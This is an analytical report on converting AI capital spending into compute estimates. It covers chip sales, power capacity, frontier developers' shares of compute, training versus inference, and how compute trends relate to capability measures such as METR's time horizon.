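Companies pay for much of a building before they fill it with chips. The sites that Epoch AI tracks take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. If spending grows quickly, this lead time makes buildings look more expensive relative to chips than they are. For example, if companies pay the $14 billion for a site a year before the $30 billion for its hardware, and spending grows 72% a year, this year's capex would contain $24 billion for next year's sites for every $30 billion of hardware. The site's share would then be 45% instead of 32%.

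The effect reverses when growth stops. Companies would finish filling the buildings they had already paid for, so computing per dollar of capex would rise for a while. A forecaster who applied the old ratio during a slowdown would underestimate new capacity.

Prepayments work the same way. According to EconoTimes, TrendForce attributes part of its higher spending forecast to advance payments that some suppliers want before they reserve components. Some of the money spent in 2026 will therefore buy servers that arrive in 2027.

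Chips usually enter use one or two quarters after they are sold. Shortening this delay gives a one-time increase in working capacity. At the end of 2025, cutting it from six months to three would have raised working capacity by a third without any more chip purchases.

Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that the time between delivery and first use of the company's newest Nvidia chips fell by about 20% in one quarter in its biggest regions. However, some of the delayed capacity from outside suppliers won't arrive until the first half of 2027. The delay varies enough between suppliers that a single figure for the industry can't be very precise.

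### Old chips

Sales figures include chips that owners have since retired, but so far there can't be many. Epoch AI's table lists about 1.6 million H100e sold in 2022 and 2023. If owners had scrapped all of these by the end of 2025, total capacity would have been only 8% lower.

Retirement will matter more when growth slows. If chips last five years, the chips due for replacement this year are those bought five years ago:

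> share of purchases that replaces old chips = 1 / (annual growth factor)⁵

The share of purchased computing that only maintains existing capacity is 0.4% when purchases triple every year and 27% when they grow 30% a year.

Owners who are short of power may replace chips sooner. The A100, the generation before the H100, uses about 1,270 watts per H100e, compared with 700 for the H100 and about 410 for the TPU v6e. A data centre at its power limit can therefore gain a lot of computing power by swapping old chips for new ones, but a cumulative sales figure still counts the old chips along with the new.

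### How much of the growth in 2026 is price?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $416 billion in 2025 and expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. Figures from Microsoft and Amazon suggest that higher component prices account for 10–15% of the 2026 total.

| | Prices account for 10% | Prices account for 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2026 | $730 billion | $730 billion |
| Due to higher prices | $73 billion | $110 billion |
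| Spending at 2025 prices | $657 billion | $620 billion |
| Growth at 2025 prices | 58% | 49% |
| Share of the increase due to prices | 23% | 35% |

About two thirds to three quarters of the extra spending therefore buys more buildings and equipment. The estimate assumes that Alphabet and Meta face price rises similar to those of the other two companies. It is at least consistent with official figures, which show US computer prices rising at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter.

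Memory prices alone could produce a figure of this size. No hyperscaler publishes the share of its capex that goes to ordinary memory, but if it was 5% across the four companies in 2025, they spent $21 billion on it. If they buy 50% more memory in 2026 at four times the price, the price rise adds $94 billion, or 13% of their 2026 capex. The price rise would account for 8% of 2026 capex if memory's 2025 share was 3%, and 21% if that share was 8%.

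If memory's share of spending were TrendForce's 47% and all of that memory had quadrupled in price, the four companies' spending at 2025 prices would have grown by only 14%. That figure is too low even on TrendForce's own data, because the 47% includes HBM, and HBM4 has not become more expensive this year.

Server shipment figures don't separate changes in price from changes in capacity. TrendForce expects cloud capex to rise 106% in 2026 and AI server shipments to rise only 32%, EconoTimes reports. Part of that gap reflects greater capacity, because a server in 2026 is often a whole rack with dozens of chips and costs more partly because it has more computing power. The same article reports that Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled over a year, mainly because Dell sold more of them, with higher prices contributing less.

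If investment grows 49–58% at constant prices and chips keep improving at the long-run rate of 30% a year, the four companies will buy about twice as much computing in 2026 as in 2025. That would be a clear slowdown from 2025, when Nvidia's shipments nearly tripled.

Other buyers seem to be making up for much of it. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for August to October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses rose 195% to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. This implies that sales to hyperscalers rose about 71%. With the same 30% improvement in computing per dollar, the total computing Nvidia sells would be growing about 2.7-fold a year, close to its pace in 2025. The 30% is the least certain assumption, because 2026 falls between two chip generations and Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, has only begun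 to ship. If computing per dollar didn't improve, the growth would be 2.1-fold.

### Counting chips instead of dollars

Because so much can disturb the conversion, forecasters may do better to start from a physical series or from chip sales.

| Series | Method | Error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's chip sales | Chip makers' revenue, combined with estimated prices and product mix | 15–20% for Nvidia's main chips in a quarter, 50% or more for some others | One to several months |
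| Epoch AI's chip ownership | Divides chip sales among buyers, mostly by analysts' estimates | Larger than for sales, especially for one company | Three to four months |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Company accounts | Very small for dollars, large for computing | About three weeks |
| Power capacity | Adds up the GW of data centres | Up to 30% from mixing facility and server power, more if the chips are unknown | Often announced years ahead |
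| Satellite images and permits | Infers power from cooling equipment, then computing from power | Depends mainly on the type of chip | Irregular, often months |

Epoch AI's chip sales series is the closest to what a forecaster needs. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and shows total capacity growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch estimates sales of 791,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000. Its estimate for Google's TPU v6e, then in its first quarter of sales, is 40,000, with an interval of 16,000 to 72,000. The total is more reliable than the figures for Nvidia's rivals because Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing power.

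Errors in the level probably persist from quarter to quarter, because each estimate uses the same price assumptions, so growth rates should be more accurate than the intervals suggest. The rows for Huawei and for Amazon's older chips are exceptions, and can't be used to measure growth within the year. The table repeats the same number of Huawei chips for each of the first three quarters of 2024, and Epoch AI warns against taking its intervals for Huawei too literally. It gives no interval for Amazon's older chips, whose estimates it calls "more speculative".

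The H100e unit also doesn't account for memory speed. The H20, which Nvidia made for China under US export controls, counts as 0.15 of an H100. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits inference, so 100 H20s may serve more users than 15 H100s.

The ownership series also assigns the chips to companies. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Estimates for individual buyers are much less reliable. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000 Nvidia AI chips. Epoch AI cites both figures but has not confirmed whether Meta carried out its plan.

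Epoch AI also uses capex to adjust the ownership estimates. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales for 2025 from about 11% to 13%, because the lower share implied that Nvidia was receiving a shrinking part of Meta's growing capex. The adjustment is sensible, but it means a forecaster can't use the ownership series as independent evidence that capex tracks computing power. The series also doesn't explicitly model chips smuggled into China. It credits all of Google's TPUs to Google, which Epoch AI plans to revisit as Broadcom begins selling them to customers such as Anthropic.

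### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's revenue is available sooner than any other series. The company published results for the quarter ending October 25, 2026 on November 17. Its data-centre revenue includes sales to most of the buyers that capex misses, but Nvidia accounts for only a little over 60% of the world's AI computing. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter also assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China.

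Growth in revenue can differ from growth in chips. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 66%, but Constellation Research reports that revenue from computing products rose 56% and revenue from networking rose 162%. A longer quarter can also inflate growth. Nvidia expects total revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, 12% more than in the previous quarter, but the January quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Scaled to 13 weeks, the forecast is about $121 billion, an increase of 4%.

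Nvidia's customer categories have probably changed as well. It put its five largest cloud and internet customers at slightly over half of data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, while its newer "hyperscale" category works out at about 69% for the quarter before. The share is unlikely to have dropped so far in three months, so the new category must include more companies. Chen's figure of 26.8 cents may therefore divide revenue from more than five buyers by the spending of only five. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) mentions an accounting investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the investigation led Nvidia to restate past revenue, estimates of chip sales would change too, since they start from the same accounts.

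### Power and satellite images

Power capacity is a useful measure because companies can't run chips without it, and utilities and local authorities often have to approve it in advance. The chips in Epoch AI's sales data would draw more than 10 GW, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. But the amount of computing power per gigawatt depends on the chip. Counting only the chips' own power, a gigawatt of A100s provides about 0.8 million H100e, and a gigawatt of H100s provides 1.4 million. Growth in power capacity therefore understates growth in computing power whenever chips become more efficient.

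Power announcements are also a poor guide to timing, because large sites open in stages and companies often announce only the final capacity. Epoch AI therefore tracks construction directly. Its staff measure the chillers and cooling towers visible in satellite and aerial images, work out how much heat this equipment can remove, and infer the site's power. They check the result against permits and company statements, then estimate which chips the site contains and convert the total to H100e.

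The method works because a large data centre's cooling equipment is hard to hide. It is much less reliable for identifying the chips inside. A site with GB200 racks has nearly twice the computing power of one that uses the same electricity for H100s, and the two could look identical from above. New images and filings also arrive irregularly, and Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point when it expects a site to have reached it, so sites may start operating later than its timelines show.

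The database also has limited coverage. When it opened in November 2025, it tracked 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, around 15% of the computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. That is too few sites to estimate the global total, but they are among the largest, which matter most for the biggest training runs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, the same rate as in the worldwide chip sales data.

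## How much of that computing power goes to frontier developers and to training?

Chip sales show how much AI computing power exists, but not who uses it or what for. At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers with the most computing power probably used a little under half of the world's total. They used most of it for experiments and answering users, and only a small part for the final training of new models. Their share has been rising because their computing power has grown faster than the world's, which can't continue indefinitely.

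### Five developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer rented or used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity it disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
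| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements and satellite images |

The five developers used about 6.1 million H100e in total. If chips take three months to install, 16 million H100e were running worldwide, and the developers' share was 38%. If chips take six months, only 12 million were running, and the share seems to rise to 51%. But a longer delay also means that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running. Using the low end of Epoch AI's range for both companies reduces the five developers' total to about 5.6 million, or 47% of the 12 million.

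Epoch AI concluded in May that the share was probably under half, and these later figures support that, though the margin is narrow if installation is slow. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on computers the table probably leaves out. Epoch AI thinks this could raise OpenAI's figure by as much as 25%, enough to push the 47% just past half.

Some of the world's remaining AI chips run recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see. Others are used by smaller language-model developers, or for video, biology and robotics models.

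### OpenAI's capacity, estimated twice

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert these figures to H100e, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and networking. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s.

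> 1 MW of H100s ≈ 690 H100e
>
> 1 MW of GB200s ≈ 1,210 H100e
>
> 1,900 MW at an average of about 916 H100e per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100e

If OpenAI had only H100s, the same power would supply 1.3 million H100e, and if it had only GB200s, 2.3 million. Epoch AI also gives a 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power instead of server power, in which case the estimate would be just over 1 million.

Cloud spending gives a second estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Estimating capacity at the end of 2025 requires the run rate at that point, not the total for the year. If spending grew by a steady percentage:

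> rate at the start of 2025 = 16.3 × ln(2.4) / (2.4 − 1) ≈ $10.2 billion a year
>
> rate at the end of 2025 = 10.2 × 2.4 ≈ $24.5 billion a year

Epoch AI's version of this calculation gives 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the power estimate. That result implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour, slightly above the $1.30–1.60 price range of long-term contracts in August 2025. At $1.40 an hour, the same spending would have paid for 2 million H100e.

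The two estimates are also not fully independent. OpenAI didn't specify which kind of power its figures measure, and Epoch AI assumed server power partly because that made its result fit the spending data better.

They agree much less about growth:

| Method | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 384,000 H100e | 1.74 million | 4.5× |
| Cloud spending | 506,000 H100e | 1.64 million | 3.2× |

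Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions. The intervals around the two methods' 2024 estimates overlap, but if the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, the power method implies that OpenAI's share grew by half that year, while the spending method implies that it barely grew.

### Why Anthropic's spending and power don't match

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI. But in a memo for its investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about 75% of its own. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, and if it did, the true gap between the two percentages is even larger.

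Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the gap, including that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the prospectus total for the first half of 2026, which can be used to check this. Subtracting the $5.6 billion for the second quarter leaves about $3.3 billion for the first, or roughly $13 billion a year. Anthropic's spending was rising, so its rate at the end of 2025 was probably no higher than that. This is at most about 55% of OpenAI's rate, so late growth explains well under half of the gap.

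Cheaper chips could explain most of the rest. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e and was spending $13 billion a year, it paid about $1.30 per H100e-hour, compared with about $1.60 for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity by power, and Anthropic also rents Google's TPUs. A 20% discount is plausible because the price of these chips doesn't include Nvidia's margin.

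Trainium2 also does less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips, so Anthropic had 75% of OpenAI's power but only 68% of its H100e. The size of known sites supports the estimate too. Epoch AI thinks one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and an Amazon site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably uses had another 200,000.

A forecaster who assumed that both companies paid the same price for computing power would have estimated Anthropic's capacity at 42% of OpenAI's, or 0.73 million H100e. That is below Epoch AI's 90% interval. Forecasters can safely use spending ratios to estimate relative capacity only if the developers rent similar chips on similar terms.

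Anthropic's growth rate needs even more care. Epoch AI estimates that the company's capacity rose 5.7-fold, from 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later. But the 2024 figure is based on spending and the 2025 figure on power, so part of the apparent growth may come from the change of method. If we base both figures on spending, assuming that the price fell from $1.95 to $1.45 per H100e-hour, growth would be about 3.7-fold.

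### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google and Meta own most of the chips their AI laboratories use, so there is no cloud bill to work from. Both companies also use AI chips for much else, and neither publishes a full breakdown.

Google's finance chief said that about half of its computing for machine learning went to Google Cloud in 2025. Google Cloud rents chips to outside customers, but it also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

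> DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%
>
> 3.42 million H100e running at Google × 46% ≈ 1.58 million

The estimate depends most on the two guesses. Alphabet's accounts give them some support, showing $16.8 billion for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, mostly shared AI research. OpenAI's research and development cost $19 billion that year, but Google pays less for each chip, so DeepMind quite likely had as much computing power for research as OpenAI. However, the accounts don't show how much of the money went on computing.

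The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40% of Google's computing capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because if half went to Cloud and 40% to training, only 10% was left for search, advertising, YouTube and the consumer version of Gemini. Google didn't say whether the 50% for Cloud is a share of power, money or chips.

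For Meta, Epoch AI estimates that 1.72 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, assigns about half to Meta Superintelligence Labs, and adds a little rented capacity. Recommender systems are the main competing use. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, which is consistent with very different shares for the lab. If 70% of capex was for AI and the core business received 51% of all capex, including the 30% that wasn't for AI, recommenders received 21 of the 70 percentage points spent on AI, leaving 70% of AI capex for the lab. If the core business instead received 80% of all capex, the lab was left with 29% of AI capex.

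This uncertainty also affects estimates of growth. Meta could double its frontier computing power without buying more chips, by moving existing ones from advertising to its laboratory. Some of this has probably happened, since Mark Zuckerberg promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute" in 2025, but it would not appear in any capex series.

### What changed in 2026

In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, but it has not published a formal estimate of its own. If each has 5.5 GW and the new capacity provides about 1,100 H100e per MW, each would have about 5.7 million H100e. Their combined total would be 3.9 times what it was at the end of 2025.

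OpenAI's spending plans suggest a similar number. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If spending grows steadily from $16.3 billion a year, that total implies a rate of about $83 billion a year by December, enough to rent 5.9 million H100e at $1.60 an hour. If OpenAI's average price rose by 30%, as market rents did early in the year, the same spending would rent only about 4.6 million.

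New contracts can cost far more than the long-term contracts of 2025. From October 2026, Google is renting 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX for $920 million a month. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the 2025 price. A forecaster who used the 2025 price to convert the payment into chips would estimate roughly three times as many as Google is renting.

SpaceX now rents out so much computing power that its own laboratory, SpaceXAI, can use far less than the company owns. SpaceX's two main sites had about 1.4 million H100e by September, but Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI could use only about 1.1 million of them in mid-2026 because Anthropic was renting the rest. Google's contract takes up another 280,000, although SpaceX is still adding capacity.

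Longer-term plans have grown too. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised the planned computing spending it shows investors by more than 40% between February and July. In August OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The campus is more than five times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025, but the lease gives little indication of when the chips will be running.

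Anthropic's prospectus has made its total computing bill much clearer, but not what the money buys. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) criticises the company for not disclosing how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually. With those figures, outsiders could apply a different price to each kind of chip instead of guessing one average.

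### Research, final training and inference

Developers divide their computing power between research and development (R&D) and inference. R&D includes the final training runs that produce released models, but also experiments, synthetic data and models that nobody outside the company ever sees. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of final runs at three companies. The table combines their results with other estimates by Epoch AI:

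| Developer | R&D share of computing spending | Inference share | Final runs' share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% | No estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | No estimate |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 79% | 21% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, 2025 | 95% | 5% | 12.3% |

(MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. Their figures cover only part of 2025, and the final runs cover slightly different periods from the rest.)

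For OpenAI in 2024, final runs were about 7% of all spending on computing (9.6% of 74%). The experiments cost so much because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so developers have to test at several scales. Companies behind the frontier should be able to skip some of this testing by copying what already works, and devote more of their R&D computing to final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to establish whether it is right.

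The OpenAI figure depends on how many years the company spread its research cost over. According to Epoch AI, press reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, R&D computing was $7 billion instead of $5 billion, and final runs were only about 7% of it.

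One model, GPT-4.5, also accounts for most of the final-run cost. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. The top of all three ranges gives $1.2 billion, or 24% of spending on R&D computing. The 10% estimate for final runs is therefore rough, but they would be a minority of R&D computing even in the high case.

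These are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, either between runs or after a crash. If final runs reached 35% utilisation and everything else reached 20%, final runs with 10% of the spending would account for 16% of the FLOP.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers used to spend nearly all of a final run on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. They now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, so this kind of training looks a lot like inference and uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu convert FLOP to dollars with this formula:

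> cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP on H100-class chips costs about $22 million at 25% utilisation, a typical figure for pre-training, and about $56 million at 10%. Denain and Wu put utilisation in reinforcement learning at 5–20% in the article but 1–10% in the appendix. As reinforcement learning takes up more of a training run, the same money buys fewer FLOP, so spending on training can rise faster than training compute.

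A developer's largest training run can shrink even while its total computing power grows. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's total computing power was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so a forecaster who assumed that the largest run used a constant share would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's training compute. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, because OpenAI had so much computing power relative to the size of its training runs.

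Reasoning models also write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so each answer takes more computing power. This and rapid growth in users have shifted computing towards inference. OpenAI's R&D share fell from 74% in 2024 to about half in 2025. Applying those shares to its year-end capacity implies that its computing power for R&D grew about 3.1-fold while its total grew 4.5-fold.

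Inference's share of Anthropic's computing bill is hard to estimate for 2026. The 40% share for 2025 comes from a reported gross margin of 40%, which means that serving customers cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. That margin can't have held in the first half of 2026, because inference would then have cost $9.8 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, more than the whole computing bill of $8.9 billion. Inference would have taken 73% of the bill at a margin of 60%, or 46% at a margin of 75%. Demand is pushing the share up, since Epoch AI reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

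The line between R&D and inference is becoming less clear. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling roughly every month. When an agent writes the code for an experiment, the computing is technically inference, but its purpose is R&D. Monthly doubling would mean 4,000-fold growth in a year, so it can't last long, but even a few more months of it could make the reported split depend on how each company classifies its agents.

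### Why the largest training run is hard to measure

Developers rarely disclose training compute for their best models. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety, and other leading developers have mostly done the same since. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. To estimate training compute for GPT-4.5, it had to use satellite images of a data centre in Arizona and guess how long the training run lasted.

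Most of the reliable figures come from companies that publish their models. Meta said it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. Denain and Wu could estimate final training runs for MiniMax and Z.ai because both companies had published most of their models and had to disclose their finances to investors. Forecasters therefore have better data on developers behind the frontier than on frontier developers.

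Released models may not include the largest run, either. Meta's largest disclosed training run of 2025 was Llama 4 Behemoth, which used 32,000 H100s and was never released. It is also not obvious what counts as a single run when a developer uses one base model for several products and keeps adding reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu count the base model once. Counting it again for every product would make training compute appear to grow when only the number of products had grown.

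Without disclosure, the chain of shares still gives a rough figure. OpenAI's capacity averaged about 900,000 H100e over 2025 if it grew steadily. If half went to R&D and a tenth of that to final runs, about 45,000 H100e were working on final runs at any time:

> 45,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 30% utilisation × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is the total for all of OpenAI's final training runs that year, so the largest single run was smaller. The one-tenth share is from 2024, and the share in 2025 may have been lower because GPT-5 needed less computing power than GPT-4.5.

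### Headroom

The computing power that frontier developers don't yet use is their headroom. While they still have some, they can grow faster than the world's supply of chips:

> growth of developers' computing = growth of the world's computing × growth of their share

Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic. If they start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year (4 / 3). It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Once the share can't rise any further, the last term in the formula becomes 1, and the developers' computing power can grow only as fast as the world's.

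To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the world's computing power to quadruple too. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, AI capex would have to triple annually (4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $9.5 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of the world economy. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, though it doesn't expect progress to stop otherwise.

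The logic is sound, because no share can exceed 100%. The timing is much less certain. The next table shows how long it would take to reach 80% from the end of 2025 under different assumptions:

| Who | Starting share | Their growth | World growth | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 4× | 3× | 5.2 |
| The same, if installation takes six months | 24% | 4× | 3× | 4.2 |
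| The same, at OpenAI's 2025 growth by the power method | 18% | 4.5× | 3× | 3.7 |
| The same, at OpenAI's 2025 growth by the spending method | 18% | 3.2× | 3× | 23 |
| The same, if the world's growth slows | 18% | 4× | 2.2× | 2.5 |
| All five developers | 38% | 4× | 3× | 2.6 |

The starting share matters less than the gap between the growth rates. The two ways of estimating OpenAI's growth in 2025 give answers almost twenty years apart, even though their estimates of its capacity at the end of that year differ by only 6%. Spending plans for 2026 support the faster estimates, but Epoch AI cautions that there isn't enough data yet to establish a stable trend.

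If capex grew 70% and chips improved at their long-run rate, the world's computing power would grow 2.2-fold. Frontier developers would use up their headroom in half the time, and their growth would then fall from fourfold to 2.2-fold instead of to threefold.

The example also leaves out the effect of the developers' demand on growth in the world's computing power. Cloud companies are building data centres because OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to rent them. If that demand speeds up construction, the two developers can grow quickly for longer with a smaller increase in their share of the total.

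Frontier developers also can't get all of the remaining computing power. Many of the chips are tied up in long-term contracts, and Google and Meta earn a lot of money from the ones they use to choose adverts. If OpenAI and Anthropic can't get more than half of the world's computing power, the time in the first row of the table falls from 5.2 years to about 3.6. They would probably approach the limit gradually, as each additional chip became more expensive to bid away from its current user. The 30% rise in chip rents in early 2026 could be an early sign.

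Some of the recent gains also came from other frontier developers. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX, its share of the world's computing power rose by nearly two percentage points (measured against the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025), but the combined share of the five developers didn't change. A forecaster who follows only the two leaders will overestimate how fast headroom is being used up.

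Each company could also devote a larger share of its own computing power to training runs. If OpenAI raised final runs from 7% of its computing to 28%, the compute for those runs could grow fourfold on top of any growth in its total capacity. This could happen only once, and it would take chips away from experiments and paying customers. But it could keep the largest training runs growing quickly for a year or two after frontier developers' share of the world's chips had stopped rising.

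## Which spending and compute series have moved with frontier capability?

All the main series have risen along with frontier capability, so comparing their trends can't show which of them matters. Comparisons of individual models give better evidence, and they show a close link between capability and training compute. But capability has improved faster since 2024, while capex and the world's stock of chips kept growing at about the same rate. A forecaster who relied on those two series would have missed the acceleration.

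### Growth rates side by side

| Series | Yearly growth, 2023–2025 | Latest yearly growth, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US data-centre construction | about 1.45× (2021 to early 2025) | no comparable figure |
| Hyperscaler capex | 1.7× | about 1.75× (four companies' guidance) |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | 1.7× | 2.1× (August–October) |
| World H100e | 3–3.3× | 2–3× (forecast) |
| OpenAI's H100e | about 4× | 3–4× (forecast) |
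| Largest known training run | 4–5×, with little data after early 2025 | unknown |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | about 17 points a year | no comparable figure |
| METR's time horizon | 8–10× | about 10× |

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon's latest doubling time at 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. Capex doubles about every 15 months, the world's H100e about every 7 and OpenAI's about every 6. Computing grows faster than spending because chips get cheaper, and OpenAI's computing grows faster still because its share of the world's chips has been rising.

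The row for training runs is the least reliable, and the largest known run may have stopped growing for a while after GPT-4.5.

### How the capability measures work

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI. It works like a set of exams that different students have taken in different combinations. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

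> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. In an example from Epoch AI, ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

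Epoch AI estimates all these values together, using only benchmark scores. An index that also used compute or release dates would automatically correlate with them. The table's figure of 17 points a year comes from the two models that fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which were released about 14 months apart.

Points on the index may not all represent the same amount of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals. If going from 140 to 150 represents more progress than going from 130 to 140, steady growth in the index would hide an acceleration.

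METR's time horizon uses a more natural unit, the time people take to complete tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can work.

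METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons. Models also did worse on messier tasks.

Capability is becoming harder to measure as models complete longer tasks. METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used in early 2026, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set. Changing the tasks can change what the series measures, as changing definitions does in spending data. When METR enlarged an earlier set in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models (METR, 2026), though most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

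The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the completion times could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possibility that remains untested.

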